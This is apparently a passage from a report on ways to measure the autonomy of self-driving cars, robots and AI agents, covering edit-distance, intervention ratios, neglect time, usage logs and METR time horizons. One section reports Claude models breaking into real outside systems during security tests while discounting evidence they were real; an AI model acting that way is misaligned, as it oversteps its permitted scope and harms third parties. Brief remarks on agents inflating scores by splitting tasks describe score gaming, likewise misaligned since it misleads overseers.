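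The other product is the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, which began carrying passengers in Austin on 3 September. Tesla assessed the car itself and declared it level 4 under a new Texas law, according to *特斯拉获L4级自动驾驶认证，技术真的达到标准了吗？* (驾驶美学, 2026), a Chinese motoring column. The declaration covers Tesla's own taxi fleet in Texas and does not change the level of customers' cars.

Federal regulators opened an investigation a day after the launch. They are reviewing about 1,000 Cybercabs and want to know how Tesla concluded that cars without a steering wheel, an accelerator or mirrors meet US safety requirements (Andersen, 2026, *Musks förarlösa taxi har börjat rulla på vägarna i Texas*). By early December they had not found a violation. But the investigation concerns vehicle safety standards, and a car could meet all of these without being level 4, so the level still rests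 on Tesla's own assessment.

An outsider can at least check that the steering wheel is missing. Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) notes that passengers cannot control the car in an emergency, so none of them can be its driver. But the missing wheel doesn't establish level 4, because somebody elsewhere might be responsible for the fallback. In 2018 SAE reserved its category of purpose-built driverless vehicles for levels 4 and 5. The 2021 edition also includes level 3 vehicles with a remote fallback-ready user, and a bystander might be unable to tell such a car from a level 4 one.

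The Cybercab supports Widen and Koopman's view that Tesla was aiming for level 4. It also supports Tesla's position, since Tesla has kept the supervised product at level 2, as it told California it would. Whether owners in 2020 were testing an early version of the Cybercab or using a separate driver-assistance feature depends on whether the two count as one feature, and more evidence about Tesla's intentions is unlikely to settle that.

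### AI agents outside their intended scope

Design intent can be clear and sincere and still be a poor guide to what a system does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models' instructions described their surroundings as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. It judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

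Anyone classifying these agents from the test plan would have concluded that they posed no risk to outside companies. The plan may have been right about their level of autonomy, since the agents were meant to work alone and did so, but it was wrong about where they would act. The closest equivalent in driving is a car that leaves its operational design domain. SAE expects level 3 and 4 features to detect the limits of that domain and not to operate beyond them. In Anthropic's tests, the limit depended on a network setting and the models' judgement, and both failed.

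Knowing the intended scope was still necessary to recognise the incidents as failures. A company that finds an agent intruding in its systems may be able to reconstruct every step the agent took, but an agent ordered to break in could have taken the same steps.

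## Autonomy as difference from human behaviour

Pittman designed his 2024 measure for use "in the wild", where an observer has a record of what a system did but no information from its maker. The observer compares the system's actions with those of a person, and the more they differ, the higher the system's level of autonomy. Outside direction here means control by people, and the observer infers its absence from differences from human behaviour rather than checking whether anyone is giving orders.

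### From actions to a level

Pittman starts with a lookup table of human actions. His example is a table for turning a car, which describes each left or right turn with three numbers for its speed, duration and angle. The same table would not work for a drone, so an observer would need many tables to cover complicated behaviour. Pittman thinks a general method for building them should be possible, but he does not give one.

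The observer then turns each action into a symbol, so that a whole drive becomes a string, much like a word. One string, O, holds the actions that the sensors recorded, and another, H, holds the human actions from the table. The level of autonomy, L, is the edit distance, ε, between them:

L ≡ ε(Σ H, Σ O)

Both sums run over every time step of the observation. Actions are not numbers, so summing them presumably means joining them in order. The edit distance is the smallest number of single-symbol changes that turn one string into the other. For example, the distance between "cat" and "cart" is 1 because turning one into the other takes a single insertion.

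Pittman's Algorithm 1 puts these steps in order:

1. While the observation lasts, look up each observed action in the table of human actions.
2. If the table contains the action, add it to the observed string. Otherwise leave it out.
3. At the end, check whether the human and observed strings contain the same actions.
4. If they do, compute the edit distance.

Pittman offers this as a loose description of the idea, not a practical implementation. A resulting score from 0.0 to 1.9 corresponds to level 1, a score from 2.0 to 2.9 to level 2, and so on up to level 5, which covers 5.0 to 5.9. He uses SAE's levels for illustration and suggests that the score could instead run from 0 to 10 to match ALFUS.

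He treats the result as a minimum level because observation cannot accurately show a maximum.

### One route, several levels

Pittman gives no numerical example, but a short route can show how the score works. Suppose a person would drive the route as left, forward, right, stop, and a system drives it as left, right, forward, stop. Both strings contain the same four actions, so the algorithm then computes a distance. Changing "forward" to "right" and "right" to "forward" takes two edits, which puts the system at level 2.

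Some versions of edit distance also count swapping two neighbouring symbols as one edit, which makes the distance 1 and puts the same drive at level 1. The score also depends on how long the observer watches. If the system drives the route twice in the same way, the plain distance doubles to 4, which is level 4.

| Times the system drives the route | Plain distance | Level | Distance if a swap is one edit | Level |
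|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | off the scale | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 12 | off the scale | 6 | off the scale |

The system is the same in every row. The expression sets no upper limit on the distance, so if a system keeps differing from people, its distance will eventually exceed 5.9 and it will have no level.

Dividing the distance by the number of actions would fix this. One trip gives 2/4 and two trips give 4/8, which are both 0.5. Multiplying by 5 gives 2.5, or level 2, however long the observation lasts. Pittman says he wants a "normalized" level, so he may have intended something similar, but neither the expression nor the algorithm includes such a step. Dividing can also hide rare decisions, though. If a car drives like a person for an hour and makes one striking decision of its own, that might add two edits to a string of 400 actions. Its score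 would be 0.025, almost the same as if it had never made the decision.

The observer also has to decide when to record a symbol. Pittman describes each symbol as a whole action but adds the symbols up by time step. If the sensors record one symbol per second, a car that takes 12 seconds over a straight stretch has two more "forward" symbols than a person who takes 10. The distance is 2, so the car reaches level 2 only because it is slower. If the sensors recorded one symbol per action, the distance would be zero.

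### Systems that get the wrong level

Every score corresponds to at least level 1, so the measure cannot classify anything as having no autonomy. Even an ordinary car driven by a person would be at level 1 or above. SAE's scale starts at 0, and Pittman himself observes that most scales, if not all, have a zero for non-autonomous systems.

Pittman's lookup table lists human actions but not the order in which a person would perform them on a given route, and Pittman does not explain where that order comes from. If it comes from one driver, a second driver who prefers to turn right first will get level 2 when compared with that driver. The observer would need to know how much people differ from one another before interpreting a system's difference from one of them.

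The algorithm discards the most unusual behaviour. Suppose the table has no entry for reversing, and the system turns left, reverses, turns right, drives forward and stops. The observer leaves out the reversing and gets the same score as before, even though reversing was the part of the drive least like the table. A system that turns left, drives forward and stops gets no score, because its string lacks the right turn and fails the check in step 3. An observer would want to know about the decision not to turn right, since the system may have had a good reason for it, such as a closed road.

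The check is hard to interpret. If it required the two strings to be identical, every score would be zero. Pittman refers to "sets" of actions, so he probably means that the order may differ. If each action must also appear equally often in both strings, the plain distance can never be 1, since a single insertion, deletion or replacement always changes the count of some action. Only systems that copied the human sequence exactly would then be at Level 1. Edit distance does not need such a check because it can compare strings with different actions and lengths.

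A robotaxi scores zero and gets level 1 if it drives just as a careful person would, even though nobody is at the wheel and its maker may have worked for years to make it drive that way. A delivery robot with a broken sensor that keeps turning the wrong way could reach level 5 within minutes. Incompetence therefore raises a robot's autonomy score under this measure, whereas it lowers the score under a measure that counts rescues.

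These cases undermine Pittman's claim that the score gives a minimum. The broken robot is not "at least level 5" if it needs somebody to fetch it. The robotaxi is "at least level 1", but that is not very informative. The score also doesn't show that a system acted unaided, since the edit distance would be the same if a person had steered it by remote control.

The levels also do not match SAE's. SAE's level 3 requires a person to be ready to take over, but a score of 3.4 does not indicate who takes over. With ordinary edits, which each count as 1, no system can score 3.4.

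### Where the edit distance comes from

Pittman borrowed the comparison of action sequences from vehicle testing. In *Observation based creation of minimal test suites for autonomous vehicles*, Wolschke, Kuhn and colleagues (2017) wanted to derive test cases from recordings of real traffic. They sorted the behaviour of other road users into categories and compared the resulting test cases to keep near-duplicates out of the final set. They demonstrated the method on an overtaking assistant combined with adaptive cruise control. According to Pittman, they compared sequences of actions using the Damerau-Levenshtein distance, a version of edit distance that counts swapping two adjacent actions as one edit. He acknowledges that their method does not produce a level of autonomy.

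For his own measure he chose an edit distance used in text recognition research. In *Using Consensus Sequence Voting to Correct OCR Errors*, Lopresti, Zhou and Zhou (1997) estimated that scanning a page three times and taking a vote among the results could remove 20% to 50% of one program's errors. In that field, a large distance from the correct text means that the program has read the page badly. Wolschke and colleagues treat a large distance between two test cases as a sign that both are worth keeping. Neither use gives a reason to think that a large distance means more autonomy.

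Braun's later German doctoral thesis on vehicle testing, *Manövergestütztes Testen für das durchgängige Erstellen, Auswählen und Ausführen von Testszenarien*, describes traffic as a series of manoeuvres, such as turns. It measures how similar two situations are as a distance, which is zero when they are identical. One use of this distance is to find anomalies, which are situations unlike any already on record. This use is the closest equivalent to Pittman's measure, which gives a high score to a system whose behaviour is rare among people. But rare behaviour can come from a fault, an unusual road or a strange instruction as well as from autonomy.

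Braun also warns that reducing a recording to an abstract model can remove the details that reveal an anomaly. Pittman's algorithm has this problem. The lookup table contains the speed, duration and angle of each turn, but the algorithm does not use them and records only that the system turned left. Other methods keep the details by comparing the recorded paths directly.

### Why difference might indicate autonomy

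The measure depends on the premise that the less a system behaves like a person, the more autonomous it is. Pittman states this without arguing for it, and his account of autonomy does not imply it. He follows the biologist Francisco Varela in describing an autonomous system as "operationally closed", meaning that its functions run from sensing to acting within the system, but such a system could still act exactly as a person would.

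The best support for the premise is probably that people have physical limits. A drone that reacts to a gust within a few milliseconds, or hovers without drifting for an hour, is unlikely to have a pilot adjusting its motors by hand. Such a difference from human behaviour is good evidence that a machine controls that function, but weaker evidence of autonomy, because a simple stabiliser could do the same while a pilot chose the route. Pittman's algorithm also discards the timing and precision of each action, which is where this difference lies.

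A car that takes a route no person would take may have chosen the route itself, or people may have programmed it to behave unlike a person. For example, a courier company could program its vans never to turn left across traffic. The vans would then differ from most human drivers on every trip because they were following human direction.

Comparing a system with the person in charge of it, instead of with people in general, makes the premise more plausible. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) do this in *The Accountability Horizon*, a mathematical study of who can be held responsible for what AI agents do. Their autonomy profile includes executive autonomy, the probability that an agent acts outside the set of actions its supervisor would approve. They count an action as approved if the supervisor would choose it with a probability above 1/(2n), where n is the number of available actions. The example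 route has four available actions, so the threshold is 1/8. If the supervisor would have turned right at that point one time in five, the system's early right turn adds nothing to its executive autonomy.

This definition avoids some of the faults in Pittman's. It allows for variation in what a person might do. A probability also cannot exceed 1 or grow just because the observer watches for longer. The other components also have limits. Epistemic autonomy is the share of the agent's beliefs, measured as information, that is independent of the supervisor's. Evaluative autonomy is how far the agent's goals diverge from the supervisor's. Social autonomy is roughly the share of its communications that the agent starts without human direction. A bystander could not calculate most of these, because that requires access to the agent's beliefs and goals and a good model of the supervisor.

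Tibebu and Shemtaga still have to assume a version of the premise. They model an agent's behaviour as a mixture of a policy aligned with the human and a policy of its own, and define executive autonomy as the weight on the agent's own policy. But the two policies may produce the same action. A nurse who independently gives the treatment that a doctor would have ordered has made her own decision, yet an agent that did the same would have an executive autonomy of zero. Behaviour that departs from the supervisor's wishes suggests that the supervisor is not in control, but behaviour that matches them could occur under full control or none.

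Their experiments do not test this assumption. They generated 3,000 random groups of people and agents on a computer and confirmed that their theorems held in every group. They note that this shows only that the model is consistent, and that applying it to real systems would require estimates of those systems' autonomy.

### What a test would involve

Pittman's paper reports no experiment. He calls the measure a theoretical construct and lists several obstacles to building even a prototype. The measure needs good sensors, a reliable way to combine their data, and enough data, though the data need not be perfect. Biased or hostile input could distort the score. For instance, a drone's operator who knew about the measure could add a few pointless turns to raise it, or fly like a typical pilot to lower it.

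Pittman also concedes that the measure covers only actions for which someone has recorded a human equivalent. He assumes that the same instrument, such as a computer vision system, recorded both the people and the unknown system. This condition is hard to meet in the field, because an army would need to have filmed human pilots with the same equipment before the drone arrived. He suggests that a more general function, possibly using generative AI, could replace the hand-made tables.

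Researchers could run an inexpensive first test by recording one car on the same routes, sometimes driven by a person and sometimes driving itself, and computing the edit distance for each trip. The score would help tell who was driving only if the self-driven trips differed from the human ones by more than the human drivers differed from one another. Even then, the researchers would still need to compare cars with different levels of autonomy, because telling a machine from a person is easier than ranking machines.

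No such test or extension of the measure appears to have followed. A later behavioural measure, presented in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026), scores an agent from its recorded interactions during each task, mainly by how often others delegate work to it and how often it consults them before continuing. The paper does not compare agents with people or cite Pittman.

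Trumpler and colleagues tested the score on AI agents playing the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each company orders stock from the next. More autonomous agents tended to reduce costs for the factory and the distributor but raise them for the retailer, and autonomy and cost were only weakly linked overall. Trumpler and colleagues conclude that autonomy is separate from how well an agent decides. Pittman's score cannot separate the two, because bad driving also increases the distance from human behaviour. However, Trumpler and colleagues varied the agents' autonomy only through prompts, and the scores fell within a narrow range, so the experiment could have missed a stronger link.

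## Autonomy as acting without human intervention

A more direct way to measure a system's independence from people is to record how much they intervene, meaning anything they do to approve, correct, redirect or take over its actions while it runs. This usually requires interaction logs or a controlled test, so the method suits a maker, or a regulator who can demand the logs, better than an army watching an unknown drone.

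### Counting interactions

In *Quantifying Turing*, Meakin (2021) refines the model behind ALFUS so that one method can compare any two systems on similar missions, even a machine and a person. Meakin separates executive autonomy (independence during a mission) from developmental autonomy (independence while preparing for it). A robot that runs alone for a week after engineers spend a month programming it has high executive autonomy but low developmental autonomy.

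Pittman reprints Meakin's formula for a Behavioural Independence Level, which rests on this ratio:

(changes in the environment's state − supervisor interactions) / changes in the environment's state

For example, a warehouse robot might change its surroundings 200 times in 20 minutes, mostly by moving boxes, while its supervisor interacts with it 10 times. The ratio is (200 − 10) / 200 = 0.95. Pittman's version also contains a 10, which could be a multiplier, giving 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, or the base of a power, giving 10^0.95 ≈ 8.9. A multiplier is more likely, because Meakin maps the result to ALFUS's human independence axis, which starts at 0, and a power of 10 is below 1 only if the ratio is negative.

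Under either reading, the score depends on how finely an observer records the run. An observer who logged every movement of the robot's arm might count 2,000 changes instead of 200. With the same 10 interactions, the ratio would rise to 0.995, although neither the robot nor the supervisor did anything differently. The ratio can also be undefined or negative. A security robot that rightly stands still all night may change nothing, so calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. If a pilot sends 30 commands to steady a drone that moves only 10 times, the ratio is −2.

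Measuring time instead of counting events would stop the level of recording detail from affecting the result. If each of the 10 interactions lasted 6 seconds, the supervisor was involved for one minute in 20, or 5% of the run. But the length of an interaction does not show how much the supervisor decided. The University of Queensland's law school describes another approach, based on how high-level a pilot's instructions are. Meakin's ratio does not include this, so ten destinations count the same as ten changes of altitude.

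### Help needed, requested and given

People also intervene for different reasons, so it matters which kind of help a measure counts. Help needed is the least human involvement a system would require to do its task well enough. Help requested is what the system asks for. Help given is what people do, whether or not the system needed it or asked for it. A robot stuck behind a pallet needs help but may not ask for any, and a passing worker may free it anyway.

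Meakin's ratio counts the help a system is given. The table compares two warehouse robots that each make 200 changes. One works perfectly, while the other misplaces 10 boxes that somebody ought to move to the right place.

| Robot | Supervisor | Help needed | Help given | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Calm | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Competent | Nervous | 0 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Failing | Attentive | 10 | 10 | 0.95 |
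| Failing | Absent | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |

The ratio varies with the supervisor, not the robot. That is acceptable for measuring exercised autonomy, since the competent robot did work under frequent interruption. But a robot's capacity for autonomy depends on the help it needs. Requests are harder to interpret, because an agent may ask for approval when it is stuck or only because its maker requires it.

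### How long a robot can be left alone

One way to measure how much help a robot needs is to stop helping it and observe how its performance changes. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) defines neglect tolerance as a measure of how a robot's effectiveness declines while its user ignores it. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) splits this measure into two quantities. Neglect time is the average time a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops below a threshold. Interaction time is the average time the person then needs to bring it back to peak performance.

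Olsen and Goodrich illustrate the idea with a robot that accepts a compass direction, drives until it meets a tree or a rock, then waits. To measure its neglect time, a researcher puts the robot and its target in random places, starts it, and times how long it keeps making acceptable progress. The average time over many trials depends on the terrain as well as the robot, because denser obstacles stop it sooner.

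Neglect time and interaction time together determine how many robots one person can manage. If an operator can leave each robot alone for 6 minutes and each interaction takes 2, the operator can attend to three others between interactions with the first, so the limit is 1 + 6/2 = 4 robots. A better control screen that halved the interaction time would raise the limit to 7 without any change to the robots. Neglect time is therefore a better guide to a robot's own autonomy than the number of robots per operator.

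Researchers can measure how much attention a robot takes by giving its operator a second task. In an experiment by Crandall that Olsen and Goodrich describe, people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot remotely under two control schemes. With the more autonomous scheme, they completed many more arithmetic tasks and drove marginally better. The difference in arithmetic was statistically significant despite the very small number of participants. This supports the expected link between a robot's autonomy and its operator's spare attention, but does not show how long anyone could have ignored the robot. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich use secondary tasks to estimate neglect tolerance itself for three systems.

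The choice of threshold can reverse a ranking. Crandall and colleagues contrast a remotely driven robot, which can be very effective but fails almost as soon as its operator looks away, with a fully autonomous one that performs steadily but less well. For example, one robot might always work at 60% of the best possible performance, while another starts at 90% and loses 4 percentage points per minute of neglect. With a threshold of 50%, a person can ignore the steady robot forever and the declining one for 10 minutes. With a threshold of 70%, the declining robot has a neglect time of 5 minutes, and the steady one has none because it never reaches the threshold.

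### The least help with which an agent succeeds

Neglect time suits work that gets gradually worse without attention. An AI agent's work often ends in a product, such as a report, that is either acceptable or not. For such agents Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", which varies the amount of help rather than the time without it:

1. The tester sets a pass mark, T, and runs the agent on benchmark tasks with nobody to help it. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
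2. Otherwise the tester repeats the tasks with a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent. This user at first only does what a level 4 user would do, such as approving or rejecting actions. Each further round adds the involvement typical of the next level down.
3. Once the agent reaches T, the tester reads its level from the record of what the standby user did.

Five rounds would require a lot of testing, so the tester may also start at the level where the agent probably belongs and work up or down from there.

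Suppose there are 50 tasks and the agent has to complete 80% of them to pass. It completes 31 alone (62%), 38 with approvals and passwords (76%), and 43 when it can also get advice (86%), so it is at level 3. A pass mark of 75% would have put the same agent at level 4, and one of 60% at level 5. Because every round gives the agent another attempt, an erratic agent may also pass in the second round by luck, even if the approvals made no difference.

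Feng and colleagues describe what they want to measure both as the involvement an agent requests and as the minimum involvement it needs. The two differ for an overconfident agent, which needs help but never asks for it. The rounds measure need, but an agent's design can create that need. An agent built to wait for approval before every action will complete nothing alone, but may complete everything once somebody is there to click "yes". It would then pass in the level 4 round, although Feng and colleagues use such an agent as an example of low autonomy. The record would show how often it asked, but they give no numerical rule for turning that frequency into a level.

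The evaluation is also in tension with Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. If a developer changed only the agent's model, replacing it with a better one, the agent would probably succeed with less help and move up a level. The evaluation therefore measures capacity for autonomy more than the design decision. Feng and colleagues present the procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it.

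### Tasks that an agent sets itself

The score that Trumpler and colleagues tested counts requests, and also takes account of who came up with each task. Three formulas define it:

Initiative Rate = tasks the agent generated / all tasks

Consultation Rate = tasks that required consultation / all tasks

Autonomy Score = w₁ × Initiative Rate + w₂ × (1 − Consultation Rate)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and add up to 1. A manager might give a purchasing agent three tasks, which the agent breaks down into nine more. If it consults the manager about six of the 12, its Initiative Rate is 0.75 and its Consultation Rate is 0.5. With equal weights, its Autonomy Score is 0.625. A company that put 80% of the weight on initiative would get 0.70, and one that put 80% on consultation would get 0.55. Trumpler and colleagues intend this flexibility, and suggest that safety-critical organisations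 may want to emphasise outside control. But two organisations can't compare their scores unless they use the same weights.

The agent can also raise its score by dividing its work into smaller tasks. If it split each of its own nine tasks in two and still consulted on only six, there would be 21 tasks, and its score with equal weights would rise from 0.625 to about 0.79. Meakin's ratio has the same weakness, although the person keeping the record, rather than the agent, chooses how finely to divide the work.

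In the beer distribution game, Trumpler and colleagues gave each agent three fixed goals, such as minimising its own costs, and tools for creating tasks and requesting consultation. They used five prompts, from one that left every decision to the user to one that made the user only an observer. Over 240 runs, the scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97, with a mean of 0.83. Most were near the top of that range, even though a fifth of the runs used the prompt that left every decision to the user.

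One possible reason is that high initiative can offset frequent consultation in the score. With equal weights, an agent that generated 90% of its tasks and consulted on every one would still score 0.45. Trumpler and colleagues do not state which weights they used, so it is hard to tell how much this mattered. The user in the experiment was a simple function that approved every request. This kept the answers from influencing the agents, but the results show only how often the agents asked, whether or not they needed to.

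### A nervous user

A user who keeps interrupting a competent system lowers Meakin's ratio, as in the table. The same user can shorten neglect time, because Olsen and Goodrich also measure it in ordinary use, as the time from one instruction until the robot falls below the threshold or the user gives another instruction. They point out that users who distrust a robot step in much sooner. But they had a good reason to include early interventions, since users often notice that a robot is heading into a dead end while it still seems to be making progress. Experienced users of Claude Code also interrupted it more often, so frequent interruption is not always a sign of distrust.

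Keeping the user constant solves most of the problem. A tester can either do without a user, as in the opening round of an assisted evaluation, or have the same trained people supervise every system and intervene only under written rules. The task also has to stay the same. In *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions*, Acosta Calderon, Mohan and colleagues (2010) used humanoid soccer robots and extended the neglect tolerance model to allow for false alarms. In their account, the complexity of the task directly affects both false alarms and the robots' performance. Keeping the required performance constant would not prevent false alarms, because the system already meets it when they occur.

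The repaired measure reflects the system's capacity for autonomy, however, and not the autonomy it exercises among its usual users.

### An absent user

When a user ignores a failing system, the log records no help, so Meakin's ratio is a perfect 1. The Consultation Rate may also be perfect if the agent does not detect that it is failing. A log with no interventions could also come from a supervisor who watched throughout and never had to act.

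In this case, requiring a minimum level of performance corrects the measure. Neglect time and assisted evaluation already have such a requirement. A failing robot drops below the threshold in the first, and a failing agent goes on to another round in the second. Anyone computing Meakin's ratio from ordinary logs could likewise include only runs that met a set standard and report the failures separately. The standard should cover the whole run, because a robot moving quickly towards a dead end scores well on current progress until it gets there.

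Even then, a failed run does not show how much help the system needed. One word from a person might have been enough, or a person might have had to redo the whole task. A tester can find out by repeating the task and adding help in steps, as Feng and colleagues propose. Replacing the absent user with an attentive one would show some of the help needed, but only for failures that the user notices, and an expert would notice more than a novice.

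### A system that avoids hard tasks

A delivery robot that refused every address across a main road could work for months without help and so score very well on interaction count. Holding the user constant would not change the score, because the user would have nothing to do. Olsen and Goodrich describe a milder form of avoidance, in which slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle.

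The fix is to give every system the same tasks, with a time limit, and count a refusal as a failure. An agent can then avoid only as many tasks as the pass mark allows it to fail. With a pass mark of 80%, an agent could decline the hardest 10 of 50 tasks and still reach level 5, as could an agent that tried all 50 and failed 10 at random. Feng and colleagues require the agent to reach the pass mark on all the main tasks. This would expose the avoidance if the tester applied the mark separately to each type of task.

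Treating every refusal as a failure is sometimes unfair, because a robot that refuses to enter a flooded street has made a good decision. It would be fairer to treat the refusal as a request for help and record how much work it leaves for a person. The Consultation Rate doesn't measure that work, since a task the agent hands back entirely raises the rate by the same amount as one that needs a one-word approval.

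The tester still has to choose the list of tasks, and the same agent might be at level 5 on expense claims and level 2 on a tax audit. Two testers with different lists could therefore disagree about its level, even with the same users and pass mark, unless they had a way to compare how hard their tasks were.

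## How long and on how hard a task AI agents work unaided

An intervention count does not show how much work an AI agent did between interventions. Some developers and evaluators have tried to measure that work by timing how long agents run before stopping, and others by estimating how hard a task an agent can finish without help.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's February 2026 study used data from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. The API data cover thousands of customers but show only single tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message. The running times therefore come from Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

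Anthropic timed each turn, which begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Anthropic finds the longest turns more revealing because they reflect the most ambitious uses, but a regulator interested in typical use would probably choose the median.

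After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. The number of users doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that this growth brought in different kinds of sessions, and that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Neither explanation involves a change in the agent. Turn duration measures exercised autonomy, so it depends on what people ask for as well as what the agent can do.

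A faster model also shortens turns. Anthropic sells a fast mode of its Opus 4.6 model that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. Suppose an agent spends 30 minutes of a 40-minute turn generating code and 10 minutes waiting for tests to run. In fast mode, generating the code would take 12 minutes and the whole turn 22. The agent makes the same decisions unaided, so it is no less autonomous, but its turn is almost half as long. Dividing the work among subagents running in parallel has a similar effect. If an agent hangs for 20 minutes, its turn gets longer. Counting the actions between human inputs would remove the effect of speed, but an agent that took needless steps would then score higher.

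Newer usage figures also don't show how long agents work unaided. A later Anthropic study analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Those 20 hours could be 1,600 turns of 45 seconds or 27 turns of 45 minutes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That is almost 25 hours, which could be one agent running day and night or 25 agents running for an hour each.

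### Why approvals fall while interruptions rise

Full auto-approval is a setting, so the share of sessions that use it measures how much autonomy the agent is granted. In Anthropic's data, both this share and the rate of interruptions rise as users gain experience. The rise in auto-approval seems to show that agents become more autonomous, while the rise in interruptions seems to show the opposite.

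Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. New users who approve every action in advance have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway, and some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked.

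Approvals and interruptions are hard to combine into a single index of autonomy. Suppose a new user approves 20 actions and never interrupts, while an experienced user approves none and interrupts twice. An index that counts every human input would rate the experienced user's agent as more autonomous, because it received 2 inputs rather than 20. An index that counts only interruptions would rate it as less autonomous, because it was interrupted twice and the new user's agent was never interrupted. A weighted index would rate the two agents equally if one interruption counted as much as ten approvals, but Anthropic's data don't indicate what the weight should be.

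Interruption rates per turn can also mislead because they depend on how long turns last. If a user interrupts once in every three hours of agent work and turns last 10 minutes, the user interrupts one turn in 18, or about 6%. If turns grow to 20 minutes, the rate rises to one in 9, or 11%, although the user steps in no more often. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of growing autonomy because the agent succeeded more often on those tasks as staff intervened less. But a Claude model judged which tasks had succeeded, and sessions can differ in how much work they contain.

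People and agents also stop the work for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. Users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context in 32% of cases, because it was slow, hanging or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to continue on their own in 7%. When the agent stopped itself, it did so to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to ask for credentials or access in 12%.

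In Claude Code, the agent asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and users interrupt more too. On the public API, however, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and only 67% on complex ones. Both findings can be true because a complex task takes many more actions. For example, an agent that asks one question in a 5-action task and four in a 200-action task asks more questions on the harder task but completes a larger share of its actions without asking.

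### Scores that a model assigns

Anthropic also had Claude score the autonomy of 998,481 tool calls from the public API on a scale of 1 to 10. A low score meant that the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it appeared to be operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged each group's scores. Automated checks on the health of computer systems averaged 8.0, cryptocurrency trading for profit 7.7, and looking up patients' records for staff and other users 3.2.

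The system checks have a familiar problem in that they are routine and, like an alarm clock, run without human involvement, yet they score higher for autonomy than trading. A separate risk score distinguishes the two, at 1.1 for the checks and 2.2 for the trades, but it doesn't measure difficulty.

Anthropic validated its classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented it from inspecting customers' records by hand. Its most specific published check concerns whether a person was involved in an action, rather than the autonomy score. Claude also had no fixed criteria for each score. Anthropic therefore recommends using the scores to compare actions and giving little weight to any single score. Averaging the scores also assumes that the steps between them are equal, which nobody has shown.

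The sample is also biased toward agents that take many actions, because it consists of tool calls rather than agents. A coding agent that edits 500 files has 500 chances to appear in it, while an agent that books one restaurant table has one. Some of the actions may also have been simulated, since Anthropic could not tell whether trades actually went through. The scores are a model's inferences about exercised autonomy from the context of one action, so they are useful for spotting trends but a weak basis for assigning a level to a particular agent.

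### Task difficulty in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do rather than the time it spends on them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

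1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times in which they succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The agent attempts each task six times by itself.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the point at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon.

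An agent's time horizon depends heavily on whether the threshold is 50% or 80% success. Suppose an agent has even odds of completing an 8-hour task, and its odds halve each time the task doubles in length. Its odds are then 2 to 1 on a 4-hour task and 4 to 1, or 80%, on a 2-hour task, so its 50% horizon is 8 hours and its 80% horizon is 2 hours. A second agent with the same 50% horizon, but whose odds fall to a quarter with each doubling, would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The second agent would be the better choice for a 4-hour task done without supervision.

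The time horizon shows how hard a task an agent can do without help, so it is roughly a measure of capacity for autonomy. METR says it does not measure how long an agent can act autonomously, although people often interpret it that way. An agent typically works several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes. Like the result of an assisted evaluation, the horizon also depends heavily on skill.

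Anthropic compared METR's estimate for its Claude Opus 4.5 model, tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with Claude Code's 99.9th-percentile turn, which lasts about 42 minutes. It concluded that people give models less latitude than the models can handle, though it acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because if the model works seven times as fast as a person, it needs only 42 minutes for a task of 4.9 human hours, and the longest turns might already be close to its limit. The median turn is far shorter, but many users may have had small jobs. Anthropic's better evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model release.

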